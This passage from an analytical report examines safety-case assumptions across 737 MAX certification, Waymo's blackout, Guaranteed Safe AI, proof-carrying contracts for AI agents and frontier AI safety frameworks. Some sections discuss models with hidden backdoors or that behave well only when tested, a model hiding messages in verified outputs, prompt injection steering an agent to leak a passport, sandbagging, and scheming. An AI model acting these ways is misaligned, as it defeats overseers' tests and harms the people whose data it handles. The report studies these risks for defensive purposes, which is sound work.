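| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Too overloaded to work reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed, with several deaths | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

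In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, but a single failure may have major effects.

A failure's rating depends partly on how the crew is expected to respond. A failure that pilots can easily correct may only add to their work and count as major, but the same failure may destroy the aircraft if they do not correct it. An assumption about pilots can therefore relax the limit by a factor of 10,000 and allow a design that depends on one sensor.

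Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and each failure causes a crash unless the crew correct it. If crews succeed 99 times out of 100, the fault causes one crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, crews could fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The FAA does not ask for this calculation because it considers estimating the probability of crew errors infeasible at present. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew will correct the failure, which in effect gives them a success rate of 100 per cent.

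### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by trimming, or adjusting, the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assessment of MCAS after the crashes. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the stabiliser in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever either angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Pilots could also disconnect the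 electric trim with two cutout switches, but they then had to trim by hand.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated unintended MCAS operation as major, even up to the system's maximum authority. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them on all its models.

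Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to MCAS. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS. A falsely high sensor reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Neither the tests nor the written analysis covered how pilots would respond to all of this at once. When Boeing decided in 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, it repeated the simulator evaluation and kept the rating. As with the Gripen, the simulator was poor evidence of what pilots would do in flight, in this case because it presented only one symptom of the fault.

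### What the crews faced

The NTSB took its account of the flights from the preliminary accident reports. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker went off during take-off, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people on board died.

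A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. They found the right procedure, but more slowly than Boeing had assumed, so the flight was early evidence against that assumption.

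Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure for the flight manual, but safety still depended on the crew's response. The procedure described the effects of a false sensor reading and required pilots to leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right one. The crew again had a stick shaker warning and conflicting readings. After MCAS had acted twice, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer at cutout. MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft dived.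 All 157 people on board died.

Boeing was partly right about how the pilots would respond. They opposed the stabiliser movements, the Lion Air crew more than 20 times. But Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, and MCAS stopped and restarted, amid alerts that called for other procedures. The Ethiopian crew apparently took the decisive step of the runaway stabiliser procedure, but the aircraft was still hard to hold level.

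The NTSB acknowledges that training, design and experience affect how pilots respond. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots in both accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop methods to validate assumptions about pilots. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

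### Disclosing and validating assumptions

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The resulting section of Title 49 of the U.S. Code directs the FAA to require manufacturers of large airliners to disclose the details, failure modes, and safety assessment of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. Manufacturers must also report new information that would materially alter what they submitted. Flight manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

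The FAA's interim policy *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* interprets "materially alter" to include any change that affects a certification assumption, such as one about human factors. Under this policy, a manufacturer that made a system like MCAS more powerful should tell the FAA if the change affected what the manufacturer had assumed about pilots. JDA Solutions' *Congress 2020 mandate for safety critical information in July 2023 notice* dates the policy to July 2023. The policy is not legally binding, but the FAA said that binding rules would follow.

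Disclosing an assumption lets the regulator examine it but does not show that it is true. Under the current guidance, manufacturers should also verify that crews will recognise each warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew do the wrong thing or nothing. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and determine which tasks or systems to change. This improves on assuming that crews will respond correctly, but once the specialists are satisfied, the analysis can again treat the correct response as certain.

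*System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) explains the new rule that the FAA issued with this guidance. The rule mainly concerns hidden failures that become dangerous in combination with another failure. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, none of them from the 2019 report on the 737 MAX. One, from 2014, is to identify and justify every assumption in a safety assessment.

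### Operational design domains and safety performance indicators

A driverless car has no pilot to correct its mistakes, so its designers must state the conditions it can handle, called its operational design domain. The domain may specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For the braking car, it could exclude icy roads. The safety case covers only driving inside the domain, so it relies on the assumptions that the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain and that conditions inside are as the engineers expect.

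UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to test such claims against data from the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a specific claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. A claim can also be false without any breach.

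Lagging indicators count harm that has occurred, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that may precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. Both kinds of indicator usually combine data from a whole fleet over a longer period than runtime monitors, which can protect a single car within seconds.

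Suppose the safety case for the braking car claims that the road provides less than 4 m/s² of braking in at most 1 of every 10,000 hard stops. The indicator needs an exposure count, which is the number of times the event could have occurred. The company counts hard stops rather than kilometres, because a fleet that drove more gently would record fewer events per kilometre on equally slippery roads.

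The fleet makes 50,000 hard stops in one month, so the claim allows an average of 5 low-grip stops. If these are independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about 0.5 per cent of such months, so the company sets the threshold at 12. If it records 13, the indicator is in breach, even if every car left enough room and stopped safely.

The breach is strong statistical evidence that the claim is false, though UL 4600 treats it as proof. The evidence is weaker if the events are not independent, since one icy morning could produce many of them. The absence of a breach is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. If the real rate were twice the claimed rate, the count would reach 12 in only about 30 per cent of months. At that doubled rate, with 5,000 hard stops instead of 50,000, the fleet would record no events in more than a third of months.

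After a breach, the company has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues list options from lowering speeds to closing certain areas or grounding the fleet. They also warn that the response may come too late, and that there may be no set of indicators that covers a complex system in a changing environment. They propose additional indicators to test the first ones, such as an alarm when a loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator was in breach.

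### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to IoT Insider, these requests go to human support teams. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

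The cars' rule for dark signals did not fail, but the support process had in effect assumed that requests would be spread out enough for people to answer them promptly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout causes 30 a minute to arrive. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Aviation engineers would call the blackout a common cause, and under FAA guidance they should consider whether one event could cause several failures.

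The problem was visible on the streets, but an indicator that tracked waiting times could have detected it earlier. Stopping the cars was still an imperfect fallback. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each vehicle as independent. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

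Waymo also announced a software update to help its cars cross dark signals "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures. Fewer requests make the cars less dependent on staff but also remove some human checks, so the safety case needs evidence that the cars can manage without those checks. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of following distances exposed the gap in RSS, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake.

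### UN rules on automated driving

The UN body that coordinates vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the first mainly requires manufacturers to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to document a safety case showing that it can perform the entire driving task safely.

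UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also continuously monitor and report on the cars' performance in service, so they can no longer treat the safety case as finished when sales begin.

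It is less clear how well this will expose false assumptions. In May 2026, shortly before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) published a list of further work that included safety case requirements and the practical side of in-service monitoring. The FIA, an international motoring federation, supports the rules but calls them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

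## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

A driverless car's safety case can exclude icy roads, but such limits are harder to set for an AI system that runs a power grid or screens orders for synthetic DNA, because its effects spread much further. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to prove that those effects stay acceptable. The proof would need a mathematical description of the world, and its value would depend on that description's accuracy.

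### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen after each of the AI system's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the outputs meet the specification in the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is no higher than some limit. Nobody has to understand the AI system's inner workings, because the proof can concern its outputs alone.

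For DNA synthesis, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each ordered sequence is below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank many versions of each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives examples from both ends.

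| Part | What it must supply | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | All effects that matter to the specification, with their uncertainty | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | A precise definition of acceptable effects | The intuitions of human judges | A formal definition that people have written or audited |
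| Verifier | A quantitative guarantee relative to the world model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not assume that the world model is exact, and suggests two ways to include its uncertainty. One is to give each candidate model a probability and average the risk of failure across them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and the system's chance of failure is one in a million under the first, one in 10,000 under the second and one in 10 under the third. The weighted average is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely model.

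When nobody can assign probabilities, the world model instead contains a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them, as with an uncertainty class in robust control. The set should be a conservative over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the real world can do and probably some things it cannot.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such sets for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 2 seconds to cross an aisle and a worker is 6 metres away. If the model allows any movement up to 2.5 metres per second, the worker can cover at most 5 metres, so the robot can cross safely without predicting what the worker will do. But it has to wait whenever a worker is within 5 metres, even if the worker is walking away. The model also doesn't cover a worker who runs at 4 metres per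 second.

### The case for proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testers can also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, or a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. Powerful AI will also create situations that no test covered, so Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change.

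They compare this with bridge building. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that with better theory the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world. A world model makes these beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Developers could also reuse a good model and specification for many AI systems, and rival countries could check a proof without trusting each other.

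They add that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires good predictions. If such predictions are possible, they argue, so is a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument is weaker than their others because a verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do, using a model that people can audit. A planner only needs to predict the results of one plan, and can correct its course along the way.

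### How model errors add up

Suppose the verifier proves that the system fails with probability at most p over H steps in the world model. Suppose also that at each step, the model's probabilities for what happens next are within total variation distance ε of the real ones, so the probability of any event at that step is off by at most ε.

Each step can then add at most ε to the risk, as in Baheri and Wei's bound for agents that use tools, so

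real probability of failure ≤ p + Hε

For p = 10⁻⁶ and H = 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Model error per step, ε | Accumulated error, Hε | Limit on the real probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | None (the bound exceeds 100%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 | 0.0011%, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

An error of one in 10,000 per step would be excellent for most scientific models, but here it makes the proof useless. In the second row, even a perfect proof (p = 0) would hardly change the result, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the model's error.

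Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote. If a system is proven safe in the model and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

An ε of 10⁻⁹ is very hard to establish by observation. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that even one kind of surprise has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per step, someone would have to observe about three billion independent steps without it. Physical laws or a controlled environment can sometimes justify such a small number.

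A conservative set of behaviours avoids this accumulation. If the set always includes what actually happens, a limit proved for every behaviour in the set also holds for the real system, with no Hε term. But the term returns if real behaviour can fall outside the set with probability ε at each step, for example because a worker runs.

### Systems that seek out the model's errors

The bound requires ε to hold in every state the system can reach, not just on average. Suppose a model is exact except in one state in a million, where its error is 10⁻³. A system that wanders at random, visiting all states equally often, has an average error of 10⁻⁹ per step and an expected total of only 10⁻⁵ over 10,000 steps. But a system that spends all those steps in the faulty state accumulates an error of 10, which makes the bound uninformative.

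An AI system that compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result favours plans that its world model wrongly rates too highly, so it may well end up in situations where the model is wrong. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used and that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

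The specification has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may track real harm well in normal situations, then fail once a system optimises for it. More capable systems may therefore need more accurate specifications.

Delgrange proposes that agents learn their world models and continuously measure the models' error. Researchers can already bound the difference between a learned model's predictions and the behaviour of its environment. But these bounds are conservative, and they often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored everything. Both assumptions fail when an agent changes its behaviour and visits new places. In a related method, safe policy improvement, the agent keeps every model that fits its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. This method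 needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general environments.

The measured error ε could also limit how far ahead an agent may plan. If the designer allows model error to add at most 1 per cent to the risk, the agent can plan up to 100 steps ahead when ε is 10⁻⁴, but only 10 in an unfamiliar corridor where ε is 10⁻³. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, so it does not show that an agent can measure ε accurately enough to set this limit.

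### Is it feasible?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the group behind the proposal, answers objections from several critics, chiefly Andrew Dickson. Dickson mainly objects that the proofs will cover only a simplified picture of the world. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing or about a transistor failing in the computer. Dickson adds that a physical model needs detailed data about the starting conditions.

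The reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the temperature, and it needs less data about the starting conditions. This answer is good wherever such a limit is available. The reply's example of a useful simplification is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this worked well enough for the robot to win some matches against people. But a robot can lose many points and still win a match, and as the reply acknowledges, nobody certified a limit on the simulation's error.

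The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. *In response to critiques* proposes a narrower check, in which a computer would model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into the cell. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres.

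That check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because a conservative set usually excludes some safe options. It would not cover a sequence that encodes a toxin, which can do harm without infecting a cell, so the specification would need another rule. Even according to the defence, the full scheme is too hard for current technology. But the defence does show that a safety proof may need a far smaller model than a complete prediction would.

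Dickson also objects that engineers can at best estimate failure rates, while the proposal's supporters promise rates of zero. The reply points out that a proof can establish a limit on the failure rate, such as 1 per cent. It also mentions weaker proofs, in which an estimate approaches the true limit as the computer runs for longer. These are much less useful for safety, because the estimate can still be badly wrong when the computer stops.

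Another objection is that guarantees may cover only short periods. The reply proposes a version of the Simplex design in which the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead to check that the fallback could still return the system to safety. But using short periods does not by itself stop error from accumulating. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a period of 10 steps adds at most 0.1 per cent to the risk, but 10,000 steps contain 1,000 such periods, so the bound on the added risk again reaches 100 per cent. The design still relies on a monitor that detects errors early enough for the fallback to work.

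Some critics worry that a very intelligent system could hide a dangerous message in an answer that passes verification. The defence suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey 10 bits. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, so the defence also suggests limiting the number of bits.

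It is also hard to write a specification that captures what people mean by safety. The defence replies that engineers can often specify which conditions to avoid in one setting without defining harm in general. It accepts that this won't work for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. It also accepts that the approach doesn't suit chaotic systems or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Dickson doesn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform people either, so the remaining dispute is about how many important risks fall within the more manageable areas.

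Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not soon enough with models and specifications, which he considered the harder part. According to the defence, AI assistants would soon help with all three. AI has since become much better at proving things, which removes much of the work. But no program can check that a model matches the world the way a proof checker can check a proof.

Finally, a buyer has to know that the system they are buying is the one the proof covers. The defence suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that these only work if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

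### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to demonstrate powerful AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that such AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

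The programme has since cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work and moved the £18 million to tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

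*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds a political reason for the change. In it, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal and now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has announced £22 million on its *Safeguarded AI* page for eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including the code on millions of Android devices.

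Proofs about software need a much smaller world model than proofs about a power grid. In the 2024 proposal's example of translating a program into another language, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Verified software has shown that such proofs can work, but also that attackers can use methods that are not on the list, such as Spectre. ARIA's change of direction makes early successes more likely, but those successes will be weak evidence that anyone can model the physical and social world well enough.

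Ammann still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. She suggests that verification of scientific models, such as climate models, may have to establish consistency rather than correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the climate. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

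### Contracts that require a proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents that spend money and send documents. Its framework distinguishes complying with a formal contract from being safe in the world. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10.

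The agent works inside a program called the Airlock. With each request to use a tool, it must supply a proof that the contract will hold throughout the action in every case the tool's model allows. The Airlock works out the exact statement to prove, checks the proof and only then runs the tool. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, or to send the passport elsewhere because a malicious email told it to, it cannot prove the statement, because the statement is false. The Airlock therefore blocks both actions without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

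Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first shows that the contract's conditions hold from start to finish for any sequence of requests, even from a hostile agent. It requires the first four assumptions in the table. The second establishes safety in the world and requires all six. The last column gives possible failures in the travel example.

| Assumption | Needed for | What it requires | Possible failure |
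|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | Compliance and safety | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Compliance and safety | Each tool's model includes every recorded state that using the tool can lead to | A booking adds a recorded fee that the model left out |
| Initialisation and control | Compliance and safety | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions preserve it | The Airlock starts the contract after the budget has already gone |
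| Execution integrity | Compliance and safety | The Airlock runs as designed | It runs a payment twice on one proof |
| Fidelity | Safety | The records remain a valid description of the world | A hotel charges a fee that never reaches the records |
| Adequacy | Safety | A world that fits compliant records is safe | The budget clause omits visa fees that the family meant to include |

Suppose the records show €1,900 of spending, and a hotel then charges an unrecorded tax of €150. The contract still holds, because €1,900 is below the limit, and the first theorem remains true, but the family has spent €2,050. This gap between recorded and actual spending is another example of Jackson's distinction between specification and requirement, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite his work.

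Coverage requires a conservative set of outcomes, one that includes everything that could happen. The proofs contain no probabilities, so no error accumulates as long as the set is complete, but a single missing outcome is enough to break the guarantee. If each of 100 tool calls has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an outcome outside its model, the chance that at least one does is at most 1 per cent.

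The guarantees can fail if the agent can act without going through the Airlock. If it could send email directly, for example, it could disclose information without any proof. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add a seventh assumption, isolation, which the Airlock's operator can support by running the agent in a sandbox without access to the network or to the Airlock's files. Isolation is sufficient but not strictly necessary. The tool models could instead allow for everything that any agent might do, but they might then be so broad that the Airlock could not approve any request.

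A formal definition of safety may leave out something the parties care about. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to require matching dates. They suggest using AI to search for such cases before anyone signs. They also recommend recording who answers for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. For example, a payment company could take responsibility for respecting charge limits, while the parties knowingly accept another risk. Compensation helps only after a failure, and the parties may need outside evidence to discover that one has occurred.

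The researchers have checked their theorems in Lean but leave practical trials for later. Those trials would have to show that people can write contracts that capture what they want, and that agents can find proofs quickly enough to do useful work. An Airlock that rejected every request would also satisfy the first theorem.

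## Safety cases for frontier AI: stating, monitoring and bounding assumptions

A contract can limit what an AI travel agent may book, but no company can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and no one understands such a model well enough to prove that it is safe. Companies therefore defend the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mainly with tests and informal arguments. These also depend on assumptions, and without a proof checker it is easy to leave one out.

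### What companies claim

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and which safeguards they will add if they find them. A company may also publish a report on the risks of its current systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one from August 2026 that covers how the company monitors its own use of coding agents.

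The frameworks now have some legal force (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit one. Under a California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

Stelling and colleagues also describe the usual arguments in safety cases for frontier AI. A company can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, for example because it fails tests of hacking skill. This assumes that the model performed as well as it could on those tests. The company can instead argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, which assumes that the safeguards detect harmful actions. Or it can argue that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, which assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in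 tests. Statistical guarantees depend on a similar assumption, that new data resemble old data.

Formal proof plays only a small part. Amazon's framework cites formal methods for verifying some of its security measures, and it received the study's highest score for showing that such measures are sufficient, 50 per cent. No company scored above 25 per cent for showing that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient.

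### Scores for stating assumptions

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. A framework scored 0 on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledged it, and 50 per cent if it covered it moderately well but with important gaps. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

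One criterion is whether a framework states the technical assumptions behind its plans for preventing a loss of control over AI, and whether the company has tested those assumptions. Examples include the assumptions that models do not hide their abilities during tests and that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, faithfully reflects how it reaches its decisions.

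| Score for stating assumptions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Google DeepMind acknowledged that such plans need assumptions, such as what a model is inclined to do, but did not list the assumptions behind specific measures. Meta acknowledged that deception could make test results unreliable.

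The criterion for stating assumptions makes up only 0.75 per cent of the study's overall score, so a company that went from stating none to stating them perfectly would gain less than one percentage point.

The scores are better evidence of a general gap than of differences between companies. Scoring involves judgement, and a company may state its assumptions in documents other than its framework. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write G42's framework. The criterion is also narrow, because a framework could score well on it without any mention of whether the company's test environments are secure.

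None of the frameworks defines acceptable risk by combining how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable. Without such a limit, nobody can calculate whether a failed assumption has made the risk too high.

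### Criticism from assurance engineers

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not address a hazard, and call the 737 MAX an egregious example.

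Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies pay too little attention to this stage. The frameworks they examined relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They say such tests give very low confidence because nobody has a theory for extending the results to untested situations. They think better of Guaranteed Safe AI, but say it addresses only three of the eight steps in their outline of safety engineering. The missing steps include analysing hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them.

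They recommend writing safety cases more sceptically, using defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. The author breaks each claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and reviewers attach defeaters where they have doubts. The author must then refute each defeater with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the author has already answered.

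To support the claim that an AI model under test cannot reach the internet, an engineer might read the settings of the test environment. One defeater is that the running system may not match those settings, and another is that a permitted connection may lead to a machine that is online. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what someone has measured (here, the contents of a settings file) from the useful claim (that the model is isolated). They also ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

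Suppose the engineer starts out 95 per cent sure that the environment is isolated. If the settings would look correct 99 per cent of the time with isolation and 50 per cent of the time without it, seeing that they look correct raises the engineer's confidence only to 97.4 per cent. Suppose the engineer instead tries to reach an outside server from inside the environment. If that attempt would fail 99 per cent of the time with isolation and 1 per cent of the time without it, a failure raises the engineer's confidence from 95 to 99.95 per cent.

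An argument from design can be even stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because it doesn't contain enough fissile material. The equivalent here would be a computer with no network hardware, but this is impractical if the model runs elsewhere and the test environment has to communicate with it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but mostly use it to justify releasing a finished model. In other industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it stayed in the air during tests.

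Feakins and colleagues recommend keeping a hazard log, which records each hazard and the actions that will reduce it, and appointing a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the risk that remains. They give the example of a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, could cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining scheming. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

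Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise covers more than release, but they find too little detail in it. Joshua Clymer and several colleagues wrote that their framework for safety cases could also apply to decisions about continuing to train a model, and other authors discuss precautions during development.

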